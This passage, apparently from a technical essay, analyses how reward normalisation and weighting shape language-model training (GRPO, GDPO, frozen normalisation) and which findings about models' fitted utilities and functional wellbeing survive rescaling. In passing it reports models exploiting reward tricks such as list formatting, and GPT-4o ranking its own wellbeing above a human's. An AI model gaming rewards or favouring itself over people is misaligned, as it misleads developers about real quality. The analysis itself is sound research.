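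| Scores of A, B, C and D | Best of two draws | Training with a penalty, λ = 1 | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0, 1, 2, 3 | 6%, 19%, 31%, 44% | 3%, 9%, 24%, 64% | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Add 5: 5, 6, 7, 8 | Same | Same | Same |
| Double: 0, 2, 4, 6 | Same | 0%, 2%, 12%, 86% | Same |
| Square: 0, 1, 4, 9 | Same | 0%, 0%, 1%, 99% | −1, −0.71, 0.14, 1.57 |

Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that when GRPO samples responses in groups of two, the higher-scoring response always has an advantage of 1 and the other −1. At that group size, GRPO uses only the order of the scores, as best-of-n does.

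Even in large groups, ignoring the unit can have a big effect. Suppose there are two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, whose scores differ by 0.01. Let λ be 0.04, the default that Vojnovic and Yun cite from a widely used training library. Training with a penalty favours the better response by e^(0.01/0.04) = 1.28 to 1, so the model produces it 56% of the time. Under Vojnovic and Yun's formula for large groups, GRPO settles at 99.96%, whether the gap is 0.01 or 100. Dividing by the standard deviation is like multiplying the penalty by it, so the penalty is weak when scores are close together and weakens further as the model settles on one response. The formula describes the result of training indefinitely, and real runs may stop earlier. GRPO's penalty also has a slightly different form. With the usual penalty and no division by the standard deviation, the target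 is essentially the same as in the second method.

If the curve relating score differences to choice probabilities is known, noisy comparisons determine the scores up to a constant for each prompt. Training with a fixed penalty ignores only that constant. GRPO also ignores the unit of the scores, and best-of-n ignores the sizes of the gaps between them, so both discard information that the preference data contained. This helps if the information was wrong, for example because annotators were less consistent than assumed.

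The opposite mismatch, where training uses score gaps that the data doesn't determine, is more worrying. If the judge never makes mistakes, comparisons determine only the order of the responses, but the fitted scores will still have gaps of some size. Both penalised training and GRPO with larger groups will respond to those gaps.

### A transformation that keeps the ranking but changes the policy

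Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, ask which increasing transformation of a reward is best for training. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where σ is the logistic function and r_ref is the reference response's score. Their aim is a model that produces each response in proportion to

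π_ref(y)·P(good)^(1/λ).

Training with a penalty gives π_ref(y)·e^(u/λ) for a reward u, so u must be the logarithm of P(good):

u = ln σ(r − r_ref).

If we take B as the reference response, the four scores become −1.31, −0.69, −0.31 and −0.13. The order is the same, so best-of-n still picks the same response. But training with λ = 1 now gives probabilities of 11%, 21%, 31% and 37%, instead of 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%. The GRPO advantages also change, to −1.55, −0.18, 0.66 and 1.07.

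The transformed reward rises almost linearly for poor responses and flattens for good ones. Wang and colleagues compare two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With λ = 1, training multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10 under the raw reward and by 1.01 under the transformed reward. They doubt that a learned reward model can reliably distinguish such responses, so the raw reward would produce a large change based on noise.

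Comparisons leave a constant free for each prompt, and because the transformation is not linear, that constant would now affect training if we didn't subtract r_ref. With u = ln σ(r), the original scores give probabilities of 16%, 24%, 29% and 31%. If we add 5 to every score, all four are 25% to the nearest percent, so training has almost no effect. Subtracting r_ref removes the constant but not the unit, and we can no longer correct for a wrong unit by adjusting λ, because doubling r − r_ref changes the shape of the curve.

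Experiments by Wang and colleagues fit this analysis. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Subtracting r_ref alone made no difference, as expected, and applying the log-sigmoid alone made results worse. Using both gave better results than the raw reward at every distance from the starting model, according to two separate evaluators. The model trained with both also relied less on tricks such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional.

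The developer still has to choose the reference response, which determines where further improvement stops mattering much. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the score that 85% of the starting model's responses fall below.

### Adding several rewards

Developers often add up separate rewards for accuracy, harmlessness and concision. Doubling one of these rewards can change which response has the highest total, just as doubling one person's utilities can change which option has the highest total utility. So even best-of-n depends on the rewards' relative scales.

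In an example with two rewards from Wang and colleagues, one response beats the reference 90% of the time for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Another beats it 45% of the time for helpfulness and 99% for harmlessness. The log-odds add up to 4.39 for both responses, so the sum of the raw rewards doesn't favour either. Adding the transformed rewards amounts to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 and 0.45. If the two judgements are independent for a given response, these are the probabilities that each response is good in both respects. The transformation therefore affects best-of-n here, although it could not with one reward. Wang and colleagues found improvements when choosing among up to 191 responses.

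This method relies on both rewards being log-odds. But often one reward is a check that gives 0 or 1, and another is a reward model's score in arbitrary units. In the next example, four responses each get a 1 or 0 for correctness and a score for style. "Normalise" means subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

| Response | Correctness | Style | Raw sum | Sum, then normalise | Normalise each, then sum |
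|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.4 | −0.41 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 8 | 8 | 1.4 | 0.41 |
| D | 0 | 4 | 4 | −0.2 | −1 |

The style scores have a standard deviation of 2.83, compared with 0.5 for correctness, so style dominates the raw sum and the incorrect response C comes first. Normalising the sum, as GRPO does, keeps the same order. If we normalise each reward before adding them, B comes first, and multiplying all the style scores by 10 would make no difference.

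### Normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method that normalises each reward separately within the group of responses to a prompt, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. The method then normalises these totals across the whole batch of prompts, which keeps their size stable as developers add rewards and doesn't affect how the rewards trade off against each other.

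Liu and colleagues mainly argue that GRPO loses information. With two responses to each prompt and two rewards, each 0 or 1, GRPO gives advantages of −1 and 1 whether the responses' total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. Before the batch step, GDPO gives −1 and 1 in the first case and −2 and 2 in the second. (Liu and colleagues define the standard deviation slightly differently, so they get 0.71 and 1.41 instead of 1 and 2.) GDPO therefore preserves how many rewards favour the better response. But with two responses it still ignores the size of the gap on each reward, so a difference of 0.01 in accuracy counts as much as a difference of 1.

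Liu and colleagues say that GDPO can give non-zero advantages when every response has the same total reward, but it cannot do so with two equally weighted binary rewards. If every total is 1, each response earns exactly one of the rewards, and its two normalised values cancel.

They compared the methods on several tasks, including calling software tools correctly and in the right format, and solving competition maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens (chunks of text).

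| Task and model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME maths problems, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Answers over the length limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME maths problems, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Answers over the length limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |

Before training, the smaller maths model had an accuracy of 29.8% and exceeded the limit 91.5% of the time. GDPO's advantage there was shortening the answers with almost no loss of accuracy. On the tool-calling task, Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Accuracy was 29.3%, but the model never learned the format. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, but this difference in spread can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary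 GRPO uses the same raw sum and did learn the format.

Other developers quickly adopted the method. For example, *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a search agent, and *APE* (2026) uses it to train a system that rewrites image prompts.

Jiang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *ABot-OCR Technical Report*, normalised four rewards when training a model that converts images of pages into formatted text. The rewards, for text, formulas, tables and properly closed formatting marks, had weights of 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. The last three counted only if the text was at least 70% accurate. On a benchmark of document pages, the model scored 91.71 before this training, 92.09 after ordinary GRPO and 93.30 after the full method. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from normalising, because the full method also included the accuracy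 condition and a mixture of training for text, tables and formulas.

In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied GDPO to image generation with two rewards. One was PickScore, a model of human preferences that mostly reflects how attractive an image is. The other was the share of items the image satisfied on a checklist drawn up from the prompt. Training the image model FLUX.1-dev on PickScore alone lowered the checklist score by 1.1%, and training it on the checklist alone lowered PickScore by 2.5%. Training it on both rewards, normalised and equally weighted, raised the checklist score by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%.

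They also compared this method with a raw sum, using a different image model and an AI judge. The judge preferred the normalised version's images in 51.3% of comparisons overall, but the raw sum won 57.2% on faithfulness to the prompt. They extracted the faithfulness verdicts from the judge's written reasoning with a keyword search, which failed in 30–40% of cases. Normalising seems to have shifted the balance from faithfulness towards appearance, which suited the judge's overall criteria slightly better.

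A third version normalised each checklist question as a separate reward, which gave faithfulness more weight on prompts with longer checklists. Checklists averaged 18.5 questions per prompt. The judge preferred Ban and colleagues' main version to this one 52.8% of the time.

### Exchange rates that depend on the sample

Normalising each reward treats one standard deviation of correctness as equal in value to one standard deviation of style. Variance normalisation does the same with different people's utilities. Weights can change this ratio, but they still apply to rewards measured in standard deviations, which depend on the responses in the current sample.

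Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a maths problem, and each answer earns a reward of 1 for being correct and another 1 for being short. At first, half the answers are correct and half are short. Later in training, half are still correct, but 15 of the 16 are short.

| Answer | Raw sum | Normalised sum when 8 are short | Normalised sum when 15 are short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but too long | 1 | 0 | −2.87 |
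| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 | −0.74 |

At first, the two answers score equally well. Later, overlong answers are so rare that being too long lowers the score by 4.13 standard deviations, while being wrong still lowers it by 2. Training now favours the short wrong answer over the long correct one, although nobody changed the rewards or the weights. If all 16 answers were short, length would have no effect. A harder problem would shift the trade-off towards correctness, because a correct answer counts for more when it is rare.

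Developers can't assume that a reward's weight determines how much the model will prioritize it. Liu and colleagues found that reducing the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.5 had little effect on how often their 7B maths model exceeded the length limit, under either GRPO or GDPO. They attribute this to the length limit being much easier to learn to meet than correctness.

A better solution was to give the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on the AIME problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. It helps because neither a wrong answer nor a correct but overlong one now gets the length reward, so the correct one has the higher total whatever positive weights we give the two rewards. This settles the most important trade-off here, between a correct overlong answer and a wrong short one, but not every trade-off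 between correctness and length.

### Fixing the exchange rate

Calculating the standard deviations from a larger sample can make exchange rates more stable. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, use the whole current batch, so the rates are the same for every prompt in it. They weight the rewards equally and add a veto. If a detector finds a known trick, such as garbled text that nobody asked for, the veto cancels any preference score above the batch average. An AI judge preferred images from the model trained with the veto to the original model's 63.5% of the time, compared with 52.6% when avoiding tricks was added as another reward instead. Their final version of the image model FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points on a public leaderboard based on blind votes.

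The exchange rates can still change from batch to batch. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, avoid this with *reference-frozen normalisation*. Before training a medical chatbot, they collect many responses from the starting model and calculate the mean and standard deviation of each reward. They use these numbers throughout training and limit normalised rewards to between about −5 and 5. GRPO later divides the total by its standard deviation in each group, but this rescales all the rewards by the same factor, so the exchange rates don't change.

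The stated reason for freezing the means and standard deviations is that the model changes quickly early in training, so constantly updating them would keep changing the objective. The main experiments compare ways of weighting the frozen rewards, so they don't show how much freezing helps.

In one version, Xu and colleagues adjusted the weights to give every reward an equal share of the average total. The scores oscillated, and some collapsed. Xu and colleagues explain that formatting was easy to learn and lost weight as it improved, so the model forgot it and had to relearn it. The method may also have had a measurement problem, because a reward's share of a total depends on where its zero is, which makes the share meaningless on an interval scale, where the zero is arbitrary. Frozen normalisation puts every average near 0 at the start of training, so the shares are close to 0/0 at that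 point.

The preferred version gives more weight to rewards that are still below a target or signal that an answer may be unsafe, and less weight to rewards that duplicate others. On 100 difficult medical questions, doctors found 9 severe errors in its answers and 21 in those of the equal-shares version. The relative weights of the rewards still change in this version, but by a rule the developers chose.

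Both batch-wide and frozen normalisation have a weakness when one of the rewards is a model trained on comparisons. Such comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, and a standard deviation calculated across prompts includes the differences between these constants. These arbitrary differences can change how much the reward model counts relative to the other rewards. They can also change which images are above the batch average and so open to a veto. Calculating the standard deviation within each prompt, and then averaging over a fixed set of prompts, would avoid the first of these effects.

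There is still a strong engineering case for normalising rewards, because it stops one from dominating the others merely because its numbers are larger. A raw sum is no easier to justify, since the raw units are often arbitrary too. But a standard deviation measures how much a model's responses vary, not how much anyone cares about the difference. If a model almost always gets the format right, its standard deviation for format will be small, and fixing the divisor at that value would heavily penalise every later formatting mistake. Developers who know how much accuracy they would give up for better formatting can set the weights to match and keep the units fixed. Those who don't know could ask people to choose between a more accurate response and a better formatted one.

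## Which findings about a language model's values survive rescaling?

Researchers can fit a utility function to a language model's answers and report what the model appears to value. Only some of these findings hold regardless of the zero and unit the researchers used. We can identify them by applying the admissible transformations to the fitted numbers and checking whether each finding changes.

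### Utilities from forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. They showed pairs of these descriptions to 23 language models, all from 2024 or earlier, and asked which outcome each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each model most questions ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

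The fitted Thurstone model has a separate average utility and standard deviation for each outcome, so the averages lie on an interval scale at best.

For the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle. A model that picked at random from each pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices are cyclic. This finding is about the choices themselves, so changing the fitted utilities cannot affect it.

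Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. They fitted a utility to each gamble as if it were an ordinary outcome, and compared it with the expected utility of the gamble's possible results. The two were closer in larger models. They need not have been close, because the spacing of the fitted utilities comes from how consistently a model chooses, not from gambles. The cautious traveller's choices among gambles, for example, did not match her strength of preference.

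If a model's utility for a gamble equals the expected utility of the gamble's outcomes, the two stay equal when we multiply every utility by a positive number and add a constant. But if they differ, doubling the utilities doubles the difference. To compare these differences between models, we should first divide each one by the spread of that model's utilities.

### Exchange rates

The most widely discussed results concern how models trade one good for another, such as lives in different countries. For each good, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

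U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the amount of the good, and a and b differ between goods. N units of good X are worth as much as M units of good Y when the two curves give the same utility, so

M = exp[(a_X ln N + b_X − b_Y)/a_Y].

By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

Suppose we replace every utility U with cU + d, where c is positive. Each a becomes ca and each b becomes cb + d. In the formula for M, subtraction removes d and division removes c, so the exchange rate stays the same. The rate is preserved only because both goods are on one scale. If the model had never compared lives in one country with lives in another, each good could have its own c and d, and the exchange rate would be meaningless.

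An exchange rate that we observe directly is meaningful even on an ordinal scale. If a model is indifferent between ten units of X and one of Y, the two have equal utility, and they stay equal under any strictly increasing transformation.

Rates that come from the fitted curve are less reliable, especially outside the range of amounts in the questions. Suppose the fitted utilities of 1, 10 and 100 units are 0, 1 and 1.9. The best logarithmic curve has a mean squared error of about 0.0006, far below the 0.05 limit above which Mazeika and colleagues discarded a good. That curve reaches a utility of 4 at about 16,000 units. But the curve 1.05x − 0.05x², where x is the base-10 logarithm of the amount, fits all three points exactly and reaches a utility of 4 at 100,000 units.

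The exchange rate between X and Y can also depend on the amount. If a = 1 and b = 0 for X, and a = 0.8 and b = −1.84 for Y, then one unit of X is worth about 10 units of Y, but 100 units of X are worth about 3,150 units of Y, or more than 31 per unit of X.

A large exchange rate can come from a weak preference. Suppose a is 0.05 for both goods, so that utility barely changes with the amount. One unit of X is then worth ten of Y if the gap in utility between a single unit of each is 0.05 × ln 10 = 0.115. If the utility of each outcome has a standard deviation of 1, the model would choose the unit of X over the unit of Y only 53% of the time. An auditor who reports an exchange rate should therefore also report how often the model chooses one unit of the more valuable good over one unit of the other.

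### Comparing two models

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar utilities. They treated each model's utilities as a vector and measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two models' vectors. To calculate it, we multiply the two models' utilities for each outcome, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both vectors.

Changing the unit does not affect cosine similarity, but moving the zero does. The utilities (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) rank three outcomes in opposite orders, yet their cosine similarity is 0.71. If we add 10 to every number, it rises to 0.99. If we instead subtract each list's average, we get (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1), and the similarity is −1. After this centring, cosine similarity equals the ordinary correlation, which depends on neither the zero nor the unit.

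Whether this affects the finding depends on how Mazeika and colleagues normalised the utilities. If every model's utilities averaged 0, the published cosines are already correlations. In their appendix, they give no normalisation rule, but they report that the utilities run from about −3 to 3. They also use correlations, not cosines, to check whether a model's utilities stay the same when the questions change.

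Otherwise the cosines are misleading. For two models whose utilities both have a standard deviation of 1, an average of m and a correlation of ρ, the cosine is

(ρ + m²)/(1 + m²).

A correlation of 0.3 then appears as 0.44 if m is 0.5, and 0.65 if m is 1. The range of −3 to 3 suggests the averages were close to 0, so the finding is probably sound. Reporting correlations would remove the doubt.

As a second measure of similarity, Mazeika and colleagues calculated how much the utility of each outcome varied among models of similar ability. The amount of variation depends on the unit of utility. Two models that assign utilities of (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) to the same three outcomes rank them in opposite orders. Halving all the numbers halves the variation, but the models still disagree just as much.

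It is even harder to show that one model cares more about something than another does. Suppose the utilities of getting nothing, getting $10,000 and saving a forest are 0, 1 and 2 for model A, and 0, 0.25 and 1 for model B. A seems to care more about the forest. But multiplying B's utilities by 4 changes none of its choices and makes them 0, 1 and 4, so B now seems to care more. Comparing the models' utilities requires a common unit, just as comparing different people's utilities does.

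We can say that A values saving the forest twice as much as the money, and that B values it four times as much as the money. So B cares more about the forest relative to money, but it might care less about the forest relative to something else.

If we used the randomness in each model's choices as the common unit, a model would count as caring more about everything just because it answered more consistently. Mazeika and colleagues found that models become more decisive as they get larger, so larger models would count as caring more about almost everything.

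In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) works out how far we can separate an agent's utilities from its sensitivity to them. In his noisy-rational model, the sensitivity α multiplies the expected utilities, so doubling every utility has the same effect on choices as doubling α.

Helzner fixes the unit by giving the worst consequence a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, which is range normalisation again. This makes sensitivities comparable across problems with the same set of possible consequences, but not between experiments with different sets, so he supports only comparisons within one experimental design.

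In simulations, his method recovered α well but could not separate the agent's utilities from its beliefs. If an option leads either to a middling result or to the worst one, its expected utility is the probability of the middling result times that result's utility. An 80% chance of something worth 0.5 and a 50% chance of something worth 0.8 both have an expected utility of 0.4. Adding choices with stated probabilities solves the problem in principle, but with a realistic amount of data it narrowed the uncertainty about utilities by less than 1%.

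Helzner also tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on insurance claims and on bets about coloured balls in urns. He varied the setting that controls how random a model's output is, and detected an effect on sensitivity in two of the four combinations of model and task. The results for the other two were inconclusive.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by training a model to match choices instead of utilities. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model to choose each option as often as a simulated assembly of American citizens did. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. A choice probability has no arbitrary zero or unit, so normalisation did not affect this target. However, pooling the citizens' votes raises the earlier question of how to weigh different people's preferences.

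### Is there a stable quantity to measure?

A finding can survive every rescaling and still be weak evidence of a model's values if the model's answers depend on how we ask. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale without a neutral answer, the model favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that answer in every comparison. Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so their experiment does not exactly replicate the one by Mazeika and colleagues.

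They conclude that the forced choice produced the apparent inequality. Mazeika and colleagues had considered part of this problem and found that models often express indifference by choosing the same letter whatever the order of the options. GPT-4o chose "A" in both orders when offered $3,000 or a car, but it chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over the two orders turns such same-letter answers into a 50% preference for each option.

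If GPT-4o had been indifferent between countries in this way, the forced choices would have given every country the same utility. They did not, so the model seems to have some tendency to favour certain countries. That tendency may be very weak, or the model may have learned to say that all lives are equal whenever it can. We could find out more by still offering the neutral answer but varying the number of lives. A model that prefers to save 11 lives over 10, whichever countries the people live in, does not have an exchange rate of ten to one.

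The two groups also seem to disagree about how stable models' answers are in general. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated across seven languages, across different wordings and option labels, and after long passages of unrelated computer code. Khan and colleagues tested five models and found that reversing the order of survey answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the results by more than the typical difference between people in different countries.

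Both results can be right, because utilities can correlate highly across very different outcomes even if small differences between them are unstable. Suppose true utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and each way of asking adds its own error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The utilities from two ways of asking would correlate at 0.96, but each way would put two outcomes whose true utilities differ by 0.1 in the wrong order 36% of the time. So we can be confident that a model prefers a kayak to an asteroid strike and still be unsure how it ranks two countries.

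Even stable preferences may affect only a model's answers to questions about preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven newer models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic.

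They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described the task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. That outcome was among those the model had ranked highest in one version of the prompt and lowest in the other. Three other language models judged which piece was better, without knowing which outcome went with each.

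| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The result for preferred outcomes is consistent with chance, since its confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%. The appeals for effort show that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognise it. The harmful outcomes show that the models did not simply ignore the consequences in the prompt.

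The fitted utilities therefore represented which outcomes the models chose, but not how much effort they put into achieving them. We would usually want an assistant to translate equally well for every sponsor, so this is not necessarily a flaw in the models. But an auditor can't infer from a coherent utility function that a model will pursue what it ranks highest.

Fitted utilities may be more strongly linked to a model's other choices. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

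Choices among gambles may be a particularly poor guide to how a model treats risk elsewhere. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave 54 models survey questions about risk, choices between lotteries and fixed payments, and real people's dilemmas, such as whether to start a new career. A model's survey answers predicted how risky its advice on the dilemmas was, but its lottery choices did not. The same was true of people rating advice on their own dilemmas. Gambles can still fix the spacing of a utility scale, but these results give us reason to doubt that a scale fitted to small lotteries will predict a model's advice about careers.

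### Is there a natural zero?

The sign of a fitted utility is normally a convention, but *AI Wellbeing* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a zero point that separates experiences that are good for a model from those that are bad for it. The paper measures what it calls *functional wellbeing*, meaning that a model behaves as though some experiences were good or bad for it. It does not claim that the models are conscious.

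An experience here is usually a conversation. As Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes the method, Ren and colleagues showed a model two transcripts, formatted as if the model itself had taken part, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They did this with 56 models and again fitted Thurstone utilities. The Center for AI Safety, where several of them work, published these average scores:

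| Type of conversation | Score |
|---|---|
| User shares a positive personal reflection | 2.30 |
| Writing good news | 1.09 |
| Coding | 0.70 |
| Legal and compliance tasks | 0.13 |
| Handling nonsensical input | −0.04 |
| Writing bad news | −0.12 |
| Tedious tasks | −0.33 |
| User in crisis | −1.34 |
| User attempts to bypass the model's safety rules | −1.63 |

If we added 0.5 to every score, the model's predicted choices would stay the same, but five of the ten negative categories on the full list would become positive. We therefore need information beyond those choices to determine where zero lies.

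One possible source is comparisons between bundles of experiences, which Ren and colleagues also collected. Williams describes these as evidence that the preferences are more than a ranking. If the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its parts, such comparisons also fix the zero. Suppose every fitted score, for single experiences and bundles alike, is the true value plus the same unknown constant k. Adding the scores of A and B counts k twice, while the score of the bundle counts it once, so

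k = score(A) + score(B) − score(A and B).

If the three scores are 2.0, 1.2 and 2.7, then k is 0.5. The true values of A and B are then 1.5 and 0.7, and an experience with a fitted score of 0.3 is slightly bad. An experience is neutral if adding it to a bundle makes the bundle neither better nor worse.

This calculation assumes that a bundle's value is the sum of its parts' values. If a model instead valued a bundle at the average of its parts, the bundle would score 1.6, and the calculation would put the zero halfway between A and B. A different pair would then give a different zero, so an auditor should repeat the calculation with many pairs and check that k stays the same.

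Adding up experiences is not straightforward for people either. Ren and colleagues adopt the idea of *experienced utility* from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who thought that a separate value judgement was needed before using it to evaluate an episode that lasts some time. In *Back to Kahneman*, Read (2024) proposes two such judgements, one of which is that the measure captures everything relevant.

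Ren and colleagues also asked models to rate each experience from 1 to 7, where 4 means neither happy nor unhappy. We could set the zero point at the utility that corresponds to a rating of 4, but the correlation between ratings and utilities averaged only 0.47 across 42 models, so the answer depends heavily on which we predict from the other. Suppose the ratings average 5, the utilities average 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A rating of 4 then corresponds to a utility of −2.13 if we predict ratings from utilities, but −0.47 if we predict utilities from ratings. If utilities are normally distributed, 2% of experiences are bad by the first calculation and 32% by the second.

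The third possible source of a zero point is the model's behaviour. Ren and colleagues gave models a tool for ending a conversation, and the models used it more often in conversations with lower utilities. That correlation would be the same wherever we put the zero, but a model's choices about when to stop can help to fix one. If an agent stops whenever continuing is worth less than stopping, we can learn from its choices which situations are exactly as good as stopping. Similarly, adding a constant to every reward can matter once an agent is able to end the episode.

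This fixes a zero point, but that point may not separate pleasant experiences from unpleasant ones. A model might continue an unpleasant conversation because its training strongly favours helping, or end a neutral one because it has learned that the topic is forbidden.

We can't learn what a language model values from the signs of its training rewards. If every conversation has the same number of answers, giving 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one leads to the same best behaviour as giving 0 and −1.

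Different methods of finding a zero can give very different results, even for people. The Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) collects estimates of the neutral point of a person's wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 10, which range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82. Questions about neutral wellbeing tend to produce higher estimates than questions about death or whether life is worth living. We would want methods based on bundles, ratings and stopping to give roughly the same zero for a language model before trusting it.

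### What a zero would allow us to say

With a justified zero point, we could say that a particular experience is bad for a model, or that a series of experiences is good on balance. We could also say that, on the published scores, a positive personal reflection is 3.3 times as good as coding.

A zero point would not by itself give different models a common unit. The Center for AI Safety's AI Wellbeing Index partly avoids this problem by measuring the share of interactions that are not "confidently negative" for a model. This share does not depend on the unit, but comparing it across models requires the zero to mean the same thing for each.

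On this index, larger models are consistently less happy than smaller ones from the same developer. Part of the difference might arise because larger models give more consistent answers. Suppose an experience counts as "confidently negative" when its utility is very likely to be below 0. An experience with an average utility of −0.5 has a 69% chance of being negative if the standard deviation is 1, and a 98% chance if it is 0.25. A model that gave more consistent answers could then have a greater number of confidently negative experiences without having lower average utilities.

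Williams raises a more basic objection. He accepts that studies of this kind have found internal states that vary in degree and respond systematically to what a model reads, but he argues that the studies do not distinguish something like pleasure from a preference, a judgement about what is valuable, a belief about someone else's feelings, or role-play. A model could use the stop tool, for example, because it judges a conversation inappropriate. He also notes that the link between utilities and stopping was much stronger in some models than in others, and that Ren and colleagues did not test whether models try to prolong good experiences.

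Inappropriateness cannot fully explain the published scores, because writing bad news scores 1.21 lower than writing good news and is no less appropriate. But the scores could simply reflect how happy or sad a conversation's content is, in which case zero would separate cheerful text from gloomy text. An experiment could test this by pairing good news for the user with bad treatment of the model, and bad news for the user with good treatment of the model.

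Some evidence also suggests that Ren and colleagues measured more than a habit of answering one question. They created images that a model strongly prefers, using only its choices between pairs. *AI "Euphorics" Experiments*, a 2026 guide to the paper, reports that these images also raised the model's happiness ratings from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7. In another test, three models learned by trial and error which of four options led to such images, and chose that option 61% to 82% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. These results support the idea that several measures share a cause, but they do not show that the cause is pleasure, and they would be the same wherever we put the zero.

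Looking inside the model does not automatically solve the problem either. Williams discusses a study by Han and colleagues, who trained a small model to navigate a maze. The model's internal activity on reaching a rewarded square was nearly opposite to its activity on reaching a penalised one. Opposite patterns give a direction from worse to better, but they do not show where along that direction bad turns into good.

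Williams suggests artificially strengthening the activity that Ren and colleagues used to predict utilities, while keeping the conversation the same, to see whether the model then tries to end it. He says Gilg and colleagues did something similar with preferences between tasks. Their intervention changed one model's choices but had no effect on a larger model.

Many questions about wellbeing can be answered without a zero point on the scale. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that researchers should track a model's functional welfare because it can predict unsafe behaviour, and that a history of rejection lowers it. Whether rejection makes a model's state worse depends only on which of two measurements is higher.

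### A table for auditors

The table lists claims that an audit might make, what each one needs, and how an auditor could get it.

| Claim | What it needs | Evidence that would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| "The model prefers A to B" | Ordinal scale | Repeated choices in both orders and several wordings, with a neutral answer available |
| "Its preferences contain few cycles" | No scale, only choices | Random triples, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses |
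| "It values one X as much as ten Y" | Ordinal scale covering both goods | Direct choices between one X and amounts of Y around ten |
| "It would take 100,000 Y to match this outcome" | Interval scale and the right curve | Direct choices at amounts near 100,000 |
| "It prefers A to B by more than C to D" | A ranking of gaps; an interval scale is enough | Choice frequencies, if the same noise curve applies to every pair |
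| "It would accept this gamble" | Interval scale based on gambles | Choices among gambles of similar size and subject |
| "Two models have similar values" | Interval scale for each model | Correlation between their utilities for the same varied outcomes |
| "Model A cares more about X than model B does" | Common unit | A reference gap that we have reason to treat as equal for both models |
| "Model A follows its utilities more reliably than model B" | Common unit for utilities | The same problems and consequences for both, with the same endpoints |
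| "The model works harder for outcomes it prefers" | Ordinal scale and a link to effort | Blind comparisons of work done for preferred and dispreferred outcomes |
| "This experience is bad for the model" | A zero that means neutral | Agreement between bundles, ratings and stopping, and tests that rule out other explanations |
| "This experience is twice as good as that one" | Ratio scale | A justified zero and an interval scale |
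| "Model A has a larger share of good experiences than model B" | A zero with the same meaning in both models | The same test of neutrality and the same experiences for both |
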